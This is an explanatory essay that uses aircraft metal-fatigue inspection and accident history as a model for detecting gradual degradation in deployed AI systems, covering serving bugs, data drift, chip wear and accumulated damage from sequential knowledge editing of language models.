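# Fatigue inspection as a model for detecting gradual degradation in deployed AI systems

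## How does metal fatigue lead to sudden failure?

Fatigue is damage that builds up in a material under repeated loads, each too small to break it. An aircraft cabin stretches slightly every time the crew pressurises it, and after tens of thousands of flights the metal may crack, although no single flight loaded it close to its breaking point. Parts that fail this way usually work normally until shortly before they break, so engineers do not wait for symptoms. They rely on non-destructive inspection, which means examining parts for flaws without harming them, and schedule inspections according to how fast cracks grow.

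In ultrasonic inspection, an instrument sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the part and records the echoes. In eddy-current inspection, a coil induces small electric currents in the metal, and a flaw disturbs them. In acoustic-emission monitoring, sensors pick up the sound a crack makes as it grows under load.

An AI system may also look normal in use and then fail abruptly. No established research field compares the two kinds of failure, and the parallel could easily be only a metaphor. Testing it requires a fairly exact account of how fatigue develops in metal.

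### From slipping grains to a growing crack

Metal consists of small crystals, or grains. Even when the load is well below the level that would permanently deform the part as a whole, some surface grains are angled so that layers of atoms inside them slide over one another. The sliding does not fully reverse when the load is removed. Leung (2020), in *Probabilistic Approach to Structural Integrity Assessment of Fatigue Damage*, describes how it leaves tiny ridges and grooves on the surface. Stress concentrates there and microscopic cracks form, which join up with similar damage in neighbouring grains over many more load cycles.

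Under light loads, this invisible phase can last for more than 99% of the part's load cycles before a sizeable crack forms. Under heavy loads, the crack appears early and grows for most of the part's life. The boundary between the two phases is partly a convention. Engineers usually count a crack as "started" once it reaches the detectable size, the smallest flaw that an inspection method finds with a stated reliability, so a better instrument puts the start earlier. Steel and titanium also have a fatigue limit, a load level below which, for practical purposes, small cracks never grow into a fracture.

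Past a millimetre or so, growth becomes much more predictable. What drives it is the stress at the crack's tip, which depends on the load and on the length of the crack together. Engineers express this as the stress intensity range:

ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

Here Δσ is the swing in stress over one load cycle, a is the crack length (half the length, for a crack in the middle of a plate) and Y is a correction for the shape of the part. Leung writes the formula without π, which then sits inside Y. In a given material, two long cracks with the same ΔK and the same peak stress intensity should grow alike, whatever the parts around them look like. That assumption lets a laboratory test on a small metal bar predict the behaviour of a wing. The growth per cycle then follows the Paris law:

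da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

N is the number of load cycles, and C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material. A longer crack has a higher ΔK, so a crack grows faster as it lengthens.

The final break happens by a different mechanism. When the crack reaches its critical size, the length at which the part breaks under its normal load, the peak stress intensity reaches the material's fracture toughness. A single load then drives the crack through the rest of the part.

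### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers show how lopsided this process is. Take m = 3, C = 10⁻¹⁰ (with lengths in metres and ΔK in MPa√m), Δσ = 100 MPa and Y = 1. If the load swings between zero and 100 MPa and the toughness of the metal is 28 MPa√m, the critical size comes out at 25 mm. Putting the formula for ΔK into the Paris law and integrating gives the number of cycles the crack needs to grow from length a₀ to length a₁:

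N = 2/(CΔσ³π^1.5) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁) ≈ 3,590 × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

| Crack length | Cycles since 1 mm | Share of the 91,000 cycles | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0 | 0% | 0.018 µm |
| 2 mm | 33,000 | 37% | 0.05 µm |
| 5 mm | 63,000 | 69% | 0.2 µm |
| 12.5 mm | 81,500 | 90% | 0.8 µm |
| 25 mm | 91,000 | 100% | 2.2 µm |

The crack takes 33,000 cycles to double from 1 to 2 mm, and about 9,400 to double for the last time. Halfway through its life, it is still under 3 mm long. An inspector whose instrument reliably finds 5 mm cracks has about 28,000 cycles to find this one before the part fails, and engineers use windows like this to schedule inspections.

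The break is sudden because the part carries its normal load until the crack reaches a critical length, here 25 mm. Acceleration alone does not explain it, since even at 25 mm the crack grows by only about two thousandths of a millimetre per cycle. A test of whether the part still works would give the same result at 24 mm as at 1 mm. The critical length is shorter under heavier loads. A single load of twice the normal size would cut it to a quarter, about 6 mm, and the crack passes that length after 68,000 cycles.

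Cracks between about 0.1 and 1 mm often grow faster than the Paris law predicts, so the law can overestimate how long a part will last. Miner's rule, the simplest way to add up mixed loads, gives each cycle a fixed share of the part's life and predicts failure when the shares sum to one. It ignores the order of the loads, which affects the part's life because, as Leung points out, one heavy load can blunt the tip of a crack and slow its later growth.

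### How accidents changed the assumptions

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its makers expected the cabin to last 10,000 flights. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near Elba. De Havilland modified the fleet to address every cause its engineers could imagine, which included wing fatigue but not cabin fatigue, and flights resumed in late March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up near Naples. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that the two aircraft had made 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Investigators then put a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised and depressurised its cabin until it tore at the corner of a squarish window, after about 3,060 cycles, including those from its time in service.

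De Havilland had run a fatigue test in which the cabin survived 16,000 cycles, but it used the wrong specimen. The company had earlier pumped the same fuselage up to twice the working pressure to prove the strength of the design. That overload permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No production Comet had gone through this, so the test overestimated how long those aircraft would last.

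The Comet was a safe-life design, in which tests establish how long a part will last and operators replace or overhaul it at a fixed age, whether or not it shows damage. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) traces how airliner makers moved to fail-safe design after 1954. A fail-safe structure has several paths for the load, so that if one element breaks, the others can hold, and inspectors should be able to see the break easily. The US Air Force continued to rely on safe lives for a while. The programme it set up after fatigue destroyed several B-47 bombers in 1958 usually set the permitted life at a quarter of the tested life.

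That approach lost much of its credibility on 22 December 1969, when an F-111 fighter-bomber with about 100 flight hours lost a wing while pulling up from a practice attack in Nevada. According to *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements* (Lincoln, 2000), the steel fitting at the wing pivot had left the factory with a crack from forging. The manufacturer's ultrasonic, magnetic and X-ray inspections all missed it. The crack lay at the wrong angle for the ultrasound, the magnetic field was too weak in such a large and oddly shaped part, and the crack was probably too tight to show on X-rays.

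The F-111 was an extreme case of a common pattern. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) compares the tested and actual lives of several military aircraft, and the Comet fits the same pattern.

| Aircraft | Life in the fatigue test | First trouble in service | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 16,000 cycles | 900 and 1,290 flights | Highly stressed window corners, which an overload had strengthened in the test fuselage |
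| F-5 | 16,000 hours | 1,900 hours | Tool mark in the wing |
| KC-135 | 55,000 hours | From 1,800 hours | Poor fastener holes in a brittle alloy |
| F-111 | 40,000 hours | 105 hours | Forging flaw |

Engineers can learn little about the worst aircraft in a fleet from a fatigue test on one good specimen. Harsher tests do not necessarily help. Lincoln recounts that a 1962 test of the KC-135 tanker, which included regular loads at 90% of the design limit, produced 367 cracks, while a 1972 test with loads up to only 62% produced 1,060. The heavy loads in the 1962 test had slowed the cracks' growth.

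After the F-111 crash, the Air Force turned to damage tolerance, in which designers assume that flaws exist. They suppose that a 1.27 mm crack is present from the first day and show that it would take two full lifetimes to grow to a dangerous length. Leung explains that when inspectors find nothing, engineers can likewise assume that the part contains the largest crack the inspectors could have missed, and calculate the remaining life from that. A clean result therefore justifies confidence only for a limited period, which depends on how good the instrument is.

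The Air Force also used a cruder method on the F-111s already built, cooling each aircraft to −40 °C and loading it to its design limit. Steel is more brittle in the cold, so a shorter crack can break it. An airframe that survives therefore cannot contain a crack long enough to break it soon at ordinary temperatures. Eleven major failures occurred in these tests. Lincoln judges that all of those aircraft would otherwise have failed in flight, and sooner than the fatigue tests had led the Air Force to expect.

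Fail-safe design also turned out to depend on inspection. In 1977 a Boeing 707 of the airline Dan-Air lost its tailplane on approach to Lusaka. The tailplane's main member had broken about 100 flights earlier, and a backup member had carried the load since then. But the relevant inspection was done only about every 630 flights. Marks on the broken metal showed that the original crack had grown for about 7,200 flights, from well under a millimetre to roughly five centimetres.

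### When small cracks join

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, was levelling off at 24,000 feet between Hilo and Honolulu when about five and a half metres of its upper cabin tore away. A flight attendant died. The captain landed the aircraft, which had made 89,680 flights, on Maui. The FAA's study of the accident, *Boeing 737-200*, traces the damage to the joints where skin panels overlapped. Glue was supposed to carry the load across each joint. Where it failed, the load moved to the rivets, and the sharp edges of the rivet holes concentrated the stress. Cracks then started at many neighbouring holes.

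Each such crack can be small and hard to find, but cracks that grow towards each other along a row of holes can merge into one long crack almost at once. In the worked example, suppose two cracks on the same line have each reached 12.5 mm. Alone, either one has 9,400 cycles left. If they meet, they form a single crack of the critical length, 25 mm, and the part breaks. When holes are closely spaced, the cracks can be much shorter than this when they join, so a calculation based on any one of them greatly overestimates the remaining life.

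Small cracks also undermine fail-safe structures, which rely on sound neighbouring parts to carry the load when one part fails. Parts with the same age and load history tend to crack at about the same time. For the wing of the KC-135 tanker, Lincoln reports that the failure of one skin element would sharply increase the stress on about twenty fastener holes. A one-millimetre crack in one of those holes, shorter than the flaw the Air Force assumes in a new aircraft, would then leave the wing considerably weaker than its design limit. An Air Force analyst estimated that between one and fourteen tankers would be lost by the time the fleet reached 13,000 flight hours, and the Air Force replaced the lower wing skins in time.

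At Aloha several safeguards failed together. Designers had assumed that a long crack would stop at reinforcing straps and let a flap of skin open, releasing the pressure safely and making the damage obvious. On that reasoning they left the skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft. The airline scheduled its heavy checks by flight hours, although cabin fatigue depends on the number of flights, and its short hops ran up flights at about twice the rate Boeing had allowed for. An FAA order of 1987 did require eddy-current inspection of two of the joints, but not of the one that failed. In one of those two, investigators later found cracks that the inspection should have caught. The records do not settle whether anyone carried it out. (A passenger had noticed a crack in the skin while boarding, and told nobody before take-off.)

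The Flight Safety Foundation describes a case of such damage after Aloha. In 1998, maintenance workers saw two cracks emerging from under a joint on a Boeing 727. When they took the joint apart, they found a hidden crack 51 cm long.

### Why damage needs a comparison

In 2007 Keith Worden, Charles Farrar, Graeme Manson and Gyuhae Park set out what they regarded as the basic truths of structural health monitoring, the practice of watching a structure in service with permanently installed sensors. In the wording on a UC San Diego page, their first axiom is that all materials have inherent flaws, as the F-111 case had shown, and their second is that "the assessment of damage requires a comparison between two system states." Usually this means comparing new measurements with baseline measurements of the undamaged structure.

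Another axiom is that "sensors cannot measure damage." An accelerometer measures acceleration, and a bridge's vibration changes with temperature and traffic as well as with cracks in a girder. Engineers have to choose a feature of the signal that responds to damage, then test statistically whether it has changed by more than its normal variation. Without that analysis, a measurement that is more sensitive to damage will also be more sensitive to the weather.

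*The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* (Farrar, Dervilis and Worden, 2025) describes an experiment on a highway bridge. Researchers recorded the bridge's vibration at 26 points and adjusted a computer model until it reproduced the readings. They then cut into a girder to imitate a fatigue crack, measured the vibration again and readjusted the model. The difference in stiffness between the two versions of the model showed where the cut was and roughly how severe it was. Methods of this type had serious problems on structures in everyday use, where conditions vary.

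Dixit, in *Discussion about the Axioms of Structural Health Monitoring*, disputes the axiom that assessing damage requires comparing two states, and calls it the most controversial of the set. The counter-examples include a shopper who rejects a bad tomato without holding a good one and a method that finds damage in a beam from its curvature alone. Worden and his co-authors had already argued that, in the beam example, the theory of how an undamaged beam bends serves as an implicit baseline. Dixit replies that knowing what to expect is not a second state of the structure. Dixit seems to be right about the wording, since nobody in these examples measured the object earlier. But the shopper and the engineer both need a good idea of what "undamaged" looks like. For a beam, the engineer can get that from mechanics. Where no comparable theory exists, it is much harder to do without a record of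 the healthy state.

For an AI system, activations and log probabilities could take the place of strain gauge readings. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes. Its context is the text available to it when it produces its next output, including its own earlier replies. As it processes that text, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and from these a probability for every possible next token. A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives about −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.6. Researchers prefer the logarithm because the values for successive tokens add up to a value for the whole passage.

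## What can degrade in a deployed AI system?

The weights of a deployed language model are a file of numbers that stays the same even after the model has answered a billion questions. Anyone with access can confirm this by comparing the file with a saved copy. Because use does not damage the weights, the analogy with fatigue seems to fail from the start.

The weights are only one part of the system people use. Chips run the model, and serving software passes requests to it and turns its probabilities into text. The operator adds settings and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's words. The system also includes the context and sometimes a stored memory that carries notes from one conversation to the next. All of these can change while the weights stay the same, and so can the world users ask about. Developers also replace the weights from time to time.

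Degradation is a lasting decline in a deployed AI system's capability or behaviour relative to its baseline. Degradation that happens all at once, for example with a software update, is a step change. Drift is a gradual change in the system's inputs, its behaviour or the relation between the two.

| What changes | How the change usually arrives | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and the world they describe | Gradually, sometimes abruptly | Retraining on newer data |
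| Serving software | In steps, with new releases; memory leaks build up | Restoring the earlier version; restarting |
| Chips | Wear builds up over months | Nothing; the operator has to replace the chip |
| Instructions and settings | In steps | Restoring the earlier text or value |
| Context | Builds up within a conversation | Starting a new conversation |
| Stored memory | Builds up across conversations | Correcting or deleting entries |
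| Weights | In steps, with each update; many updates may add up | Restoring a saved copy |

### Three bugs in one month

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to complain of worse answers. At first the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but by late August they had become so frequent and persistent that it opened an investigation. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that served the model.

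The first bug appeared on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle a context of a million tokens, and a routing error sent some short requests to them. This affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and accidentally sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

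Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the 0.8% share was growing by itself. A second change multiplied it by twenty, and daily measurements up to 28 August would not have helped to predict the jump. A crack's length does help to predict its growth, so the crack in the worked example is a poor match, even though a chart of the share would look rather like it, with weeks of almost nothing and then a steep rise. The closer match in metal is a dormant flaw that meets a heavier load.

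The second bug came from a wrong setting on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. A few people who asked a question in English found a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when choosing the next one. They added a workaround, and later found that some steps of the calculation ran at higher numerical precision than others, so the steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 they corrected this and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes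 returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The failures depended on unrelated operations that ran before and after the method, and even on whether debugging tools were running.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which a test that scores only the end result can miss. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load balancing. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live system.

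### The model that lost its reasoning

In spring 2026, quality declined again, this time in Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the model weights were unaffected. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had made three unrelated changes to the product.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Long thinking had sometimes made the tool appear frozen, and internal tests showed only slightly weaker results at medium effort. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, but most left the default unchanged. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

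The second change, on 26 March, affected the model's record of its reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this record in the context so that the model can refer at each turn to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Because of a bug, it was instead cleared on every turn for the rest of the session. Only the latest block of reasoning survived, and if the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

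This fault behaved more like fatigue than any other in these investigations, because the loss built up turn by turn while the program kept running. Unlike a crack, the fault had a definite trigger, the idle hour, and ended with the session.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

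The last change was an instruction, added to the system prompt on 16 April, to keep the final answer under 100 words in most cases and text between tool calls under 25. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

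Meanwhile, Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, had found signs of the decline in the tool's own records. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before studying the material, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Logs like these can serve as a baseline because they record how the tool behaved before anyone suspected a fault.

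### How several steps can look like decay

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, grew around mid-September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team found no single large cause. The team moved all staff to the same setup as outside customers and removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches for individual functions. It also tested each type of hardware and trained statistical models to find which characteristics of a request correlated with users staying or leaving.

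OpenAI found several smaller issues. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI withdrew it. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. Compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its context and continues from the summary, lowered accuracy each time it happened within a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. Users had also connected more and more external tools to Codex, a drift in usage that would not appear in any software update.

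The pattern has continued with newer models. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, lists several causes of complaints about GPT-6 Astra in Codex. An optional context-management experiment, which affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make the model stop early or reply to old messages. Some servers had wrong settings. Some "skills", reusable instructions that people had written for earlier models, had not changed but ran too often with the new model or kept it from checking its work.

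Anthropic wrote of the 2026 case that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation." For example, suppose that 5% of sessions normally go badly, and that five separate faults arrive on different days over a month. Each fault doubles the failure rate to 10% for a different tenth of users. An affected user's failure rate doubles overnight, but the rate across all users climbs from 5% to 7.5% over the month, in steps of half a percentage point. If the company checks 1,000 sessions a day, chance alone typically moves the daily figure by about 0.7 points, which is more than each step. The chart therefore shows a ragged upward slope that looks like slow decay.

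Sorting the sessions by group makes the steps visible again. In the week after one of the faults begins, the company checks about 700 sessions from the affected tenth. Their failure rate is five percentage points higher than the week before, roughly three and a half times the difference that chance would typically produce. Across all 7,000 sessions, the same fault raises the failure rate by half a point, only 1.3 times the typical chance difference. But engineers can sort the sessions only if they guess what the affected users have in common, which might be a type of chip, a software version or a habit of leaving sessions idle. The Codex team improved its feedback command partly so that it could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer.

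Once engineers had found a faulty change, they could usually reverse or patch it within days, which no one can do with a crack. Finding the change took longer, and the routing error lasted a month before Anthropic deployed a fix. For faults of this kind, a dated record of every change is probably more useful than an estimate of remaining life.

### When the world moves and the model does not

Real slow decline does occur in predictive models, which estimate something like a patient's risk of dying or tomorrow's temperature from past records. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, classify the causes by what has changed. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome:

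- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes, so the model meets a different mix of cases. A model trained on elderly patients might be used on younger ones, in whom the same signs still mean the same disease.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes, so the outcome becomes more or less common, as in an epidemic.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs call for a different answer, for example after doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

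An obvious test can miss this effect. A model trained where 10% of patients develop sepsis may underestimate the risk where 20% do, while still ranking patients correctly from low to high risk. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The ranking stayed stable, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would not have noticed that the predicted risks had moved away from the real rates.

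They also count language models among the systems that drift, but the evidence for this is harder to interpret. When researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam several months later, 25.5% of its answers changed. The new answers were not necessarily worse, and a model whose output is partly random may give different answers even on the same day. Developers also update these models, so a difference between two dates may come from a step change rather than gradual drift.

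Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, had earlier tried to measure ageing directly. They took 32 sets of dated records on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, leaving out any with abrupt changes, and combined each with four standard types of model. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date t₀ and tested it on data from dT days later. Their measure was the relative error:

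E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, so a value of 2 means the error has doubled since training. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations. Often the error rose gradually, but sometimes it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network was accurate for a year before it began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error stayed fairly low but the gap between the best and worst results widened, which an average would hide.

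Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data cannot fully explain ageing. Two models aged differently on the same data, so the choice of model also matters. A trained model does not change between tests, but its fit to the data gets worse. A neural network may work well within the range of its training data and fail just outside it, so inputs that move gradually towards the edge of that range could make it fail suddenly. The edge would then be a fair counterpart to a crack's critical size, although the experiment did not test this explanation. Each point on the experiment's curves also comes from a separate deployment, so a curve is more like the accident record of a fleet than the growth of a single crack.

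Retraining on newer data usually restores the fit, but Guan and colleagues warn that it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older knowledge as it learns from new cases.

### Leaking memory and worn chips

The software that runs a model can degrade even if nobody changes it. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran a small language model on six server setups for 36 hours each. Response times and output barely changed, but the serving software's memory use grew slowly in every setup. In the three main setups, it grew by 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. At the fastest of these rates, the leak would take about nine months to use up a gigabyte, and restarting the software frees the memory. The leak persisted when they ran one of the servers far below its limit, so heavy load was not the cause.

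Computer chips physically wear out. A worn chip can return wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, and says that a device may start failing its checks only after months of use. When a faulty chip runs a model, its errors can reach thousands of users.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, the chips that run most large models, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults. Another quarter was found within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time, and the damage was irreversible. The vendor's analysis suggests that repeated intensive computation gradually alters the electrical resistance of the circuits,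 which is very close to fatigue.

Temperature, clock speed and memory error counts looked the same on the defective GPUs as on healthy ones. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many faults appear only in particular calculations with particular numbers. When Zheng and colleagues reran the work that had first exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million runs. The timeline is tentative, since 40% of 23 is only about nine chips. It also shows when engineers found each fault, which, as with cracks, may be well after the fault began.

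*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor identified 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is about one incident per two million GPU-hours, or one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. All the faults recurred on the same devices, but not reliably. When the team trained the same small model 50 times with identical settings on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong, so a single clean test is weak evidence that a GPU is sound.

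Both ByteDance studies concern training, during which a wrong result can affect the weights. In a deployed system, the saved weights remain intact, so moving the model to a healthy chip ends the problem.

### What counts as damage?

An inspector can state the damage to a cracked part in millimetres. AI systems have no agreed equivalent. Guan and colleagues offer a formal test, in which a model f has degraded at time t if

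m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ_m

Here m is a score such as accuracy, D_t is recent data with known answers, D_val is the validation data that provide the baseline, and δ_m is a margin fixed in advance. This comparison is clear and practical, but it measures only whether the system still works.

The result also depends on the choice of score. Anthropic's limit on the length of answers did not lower scores in the first set of tests, but it lowered one score by 3% in later tests. Lower reasoning effort seemed a reasonable trade to the company, which wanted faster answers, but many of its users saw it as damage, a kind of disagreement that engineers do not have about cracks.

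Damage to a deployed system, as distinct from the degradation it causes, can mean a lasting change in any part of the system that has degraded it or will do so if the change continues. "Lasting" means that the change persists until someone repairs it, which excludes a single bad answer. The definition covers both Anthropic's routing error, which did harm from the first day, and a memory leak that no user has noticed yet. It does not supply a common unit, since leaks are measured in kilobytes, chip faults in wrong results per million calculations, and routing errors in shares of traffic.

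The memory leak is the easiest of these to treat like a crack, because it has a measurable size, a fairly steady rate of growth and a known limit, so an operator can work out when to restart the server. A model's behaviour is usually measured by a test score, which may not change until the failure has begun.

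## Do repeated changes to a model's weights build up to a collapse?

Answering questions does not change a model's weights, but developers sometimes change them on purpose. The closest known parallel to fatigue is sequential knowledge editing, in which researchers rewrite facts in a model's weights one after another. They do this because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. Each edit is small and usually appears to succeed, but after hundreds or thousands of edits, some models could no longer write a coherent sentence.

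### What an edit does to a weight matrix

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains a grid of weights, the matrix W, that turns a list of incoming activations, k, into a list of outgoing ones, Wk. Editing methods treat k as a key that stands for a subject, and Wk as the information the model retrieves about that subject.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, explain the procedure with a deliberately false fact, that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore. The method starts by leaving the weights alone and searching for an output v* that would make the model continue "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". It then changes W so that the key for Malaysia produces v*, while other keys produce almost the same output as before. A popular method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing)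 makes this change with a single formula:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk) × kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The correction, v* − Wk, is the difference between the desired and current outputs for the key k. The rest of the formula ensures that the output for k changes by exactly this amount. C summarises the keys of many other facts and helps the method avoid disturbing them. But the output for any other key q still changes by a fraction of the correction. That fraction is kᵀC⁻¹q / (kᵀC⁻¹k), which is rarely exactly zero.

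Suppose each edit to a model also shifts its output on an unrelated fact by 5% of the intended correction. One edit will hardly affect that output. If the corrections are equally large and point in random directions, 100 edits shift it by about half of one full correction, and 1,000 edits by about 1.6 full corrections. If they all point the same way, 100 edits shift it by five full corrections. So edits that are individually harmless can add up to damage, and the damage builds up faster when they tend to push in the same direction.

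### The first reports of collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (January 2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli tested how a long series of edits affects a model. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights, using a dataset of false statements called CounterFact. About every ten edits, they checked whether the earlier edits had lasted and tested the model on four language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

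With ROME, nearly every edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and became slightly worse at the tasks. Between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit made the model forget most of the earlier edits and fail the tasks, and new edits gradually stopped working. That edit also sharply increased the distance between the edited layer's weights and their original values, which had grown slowly until then. MEMIT, a related method that spreads each edit over several layers, lasted longer, but GPT-J edited with MEMIT also began to forget abruptly after about 1,400 edits.

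This collapse resembles a crack reaching its critical size only if the earlier edits contributed to it. To test whether they had, Gupta and colleagues took the fact that had broken the model and edited it into a fresh copy. With ROME, the fresh copy broke too, so the collapse was not like fatigue, which takes repeated loading. They named these edits "disabling edits" and found that they moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. With MEMIT, the fresh copy survived, which suggests that its collapse did depend on the earlier edits.

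### A bug in the program

Two months later, *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the disabling edits to ROME's original published code. ROME is supposed to average the key over several versions of the prompt, each with random text in front, so that an edit works in different contexts. The code used this average in some parts of the formula and the key from the bare prompt in others.

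Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same error and worked out why it mattered only for certain facts. The denominator in the weight update should combine a key with itself, which keeps it well away from zero, but the program combined two different keys, so the result could come very close to zero. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the first token of a text has unusual activations, so a prompt that starts with a one-word subject, such as "Canada is a part of", has a key quite unlike the average. The denominator averaged 0.04 for the facts that broke GPT-2 XL, compared with 9.6 for normal facts, and dividing by such a small number changed the weights enormously.

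The bug also seems to explain why the collapse came when it did. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, had tested the CounterFact statements one at a time, and 85 of about 21,900, or roughly one in 260, broke GPT-J with a single ROME edit. If statements are picked at random, the first bad one will therefore come after about 260 edits on average, with about a two-in-three chance that it falls between the 100th and the 1,000th. This broadly fits the January results. It also means that the number of earlier edits did not affect the chance that the next one would break the model, whereas in metal fatigue every load cycle brings the break closer.

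With the corrected program, Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J without a collapse. At the end, the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 97.9% of cases, compared with 62.4% for the original program. The most difficult facts, however, were still a problem. When Yang and colleagues applied their own correction to the statements that had broken GPT-2 XL, the model did not collapse, but it learned only about 5% of them. The success rate rose to 100% when they also put random text in front of the test prompts.

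Edited models still declined gradually after the programming error in ROME was corrected. *Rebuilding ROME* reports that 80.6% of related facts remained intact when each of 5,000 edits was made on a fresh copy of GPT-J, compared with 59.5% when the edits were made one after another on the same copy. The paper also acknowledges that general abilities still deteriorate over long series of edits. The MEMIT result is still evidence that damage accumulates, since the edit that triggered the collapse did no such harm to a fresh model. However, much of the resemblance to fatigue in the original ROME experiments came from the programming error.

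### A number that grows with every edit

Later work found that the norm of a model's edited weight matrices grows steadily as edits accumulate. The norm measures a matrix's overall size, usually as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits with each of four methods, and the norm increased with all of them.

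In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta and colleagues edited 10,000 facts, in batches of 100, in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The norm of the edited matrices rose with every batch. MEMIT increased it to more than ten times its original value, while AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to keep edits from disturbing existing knowledge, doubled it. The norms of matrices in unedited layers did not change.

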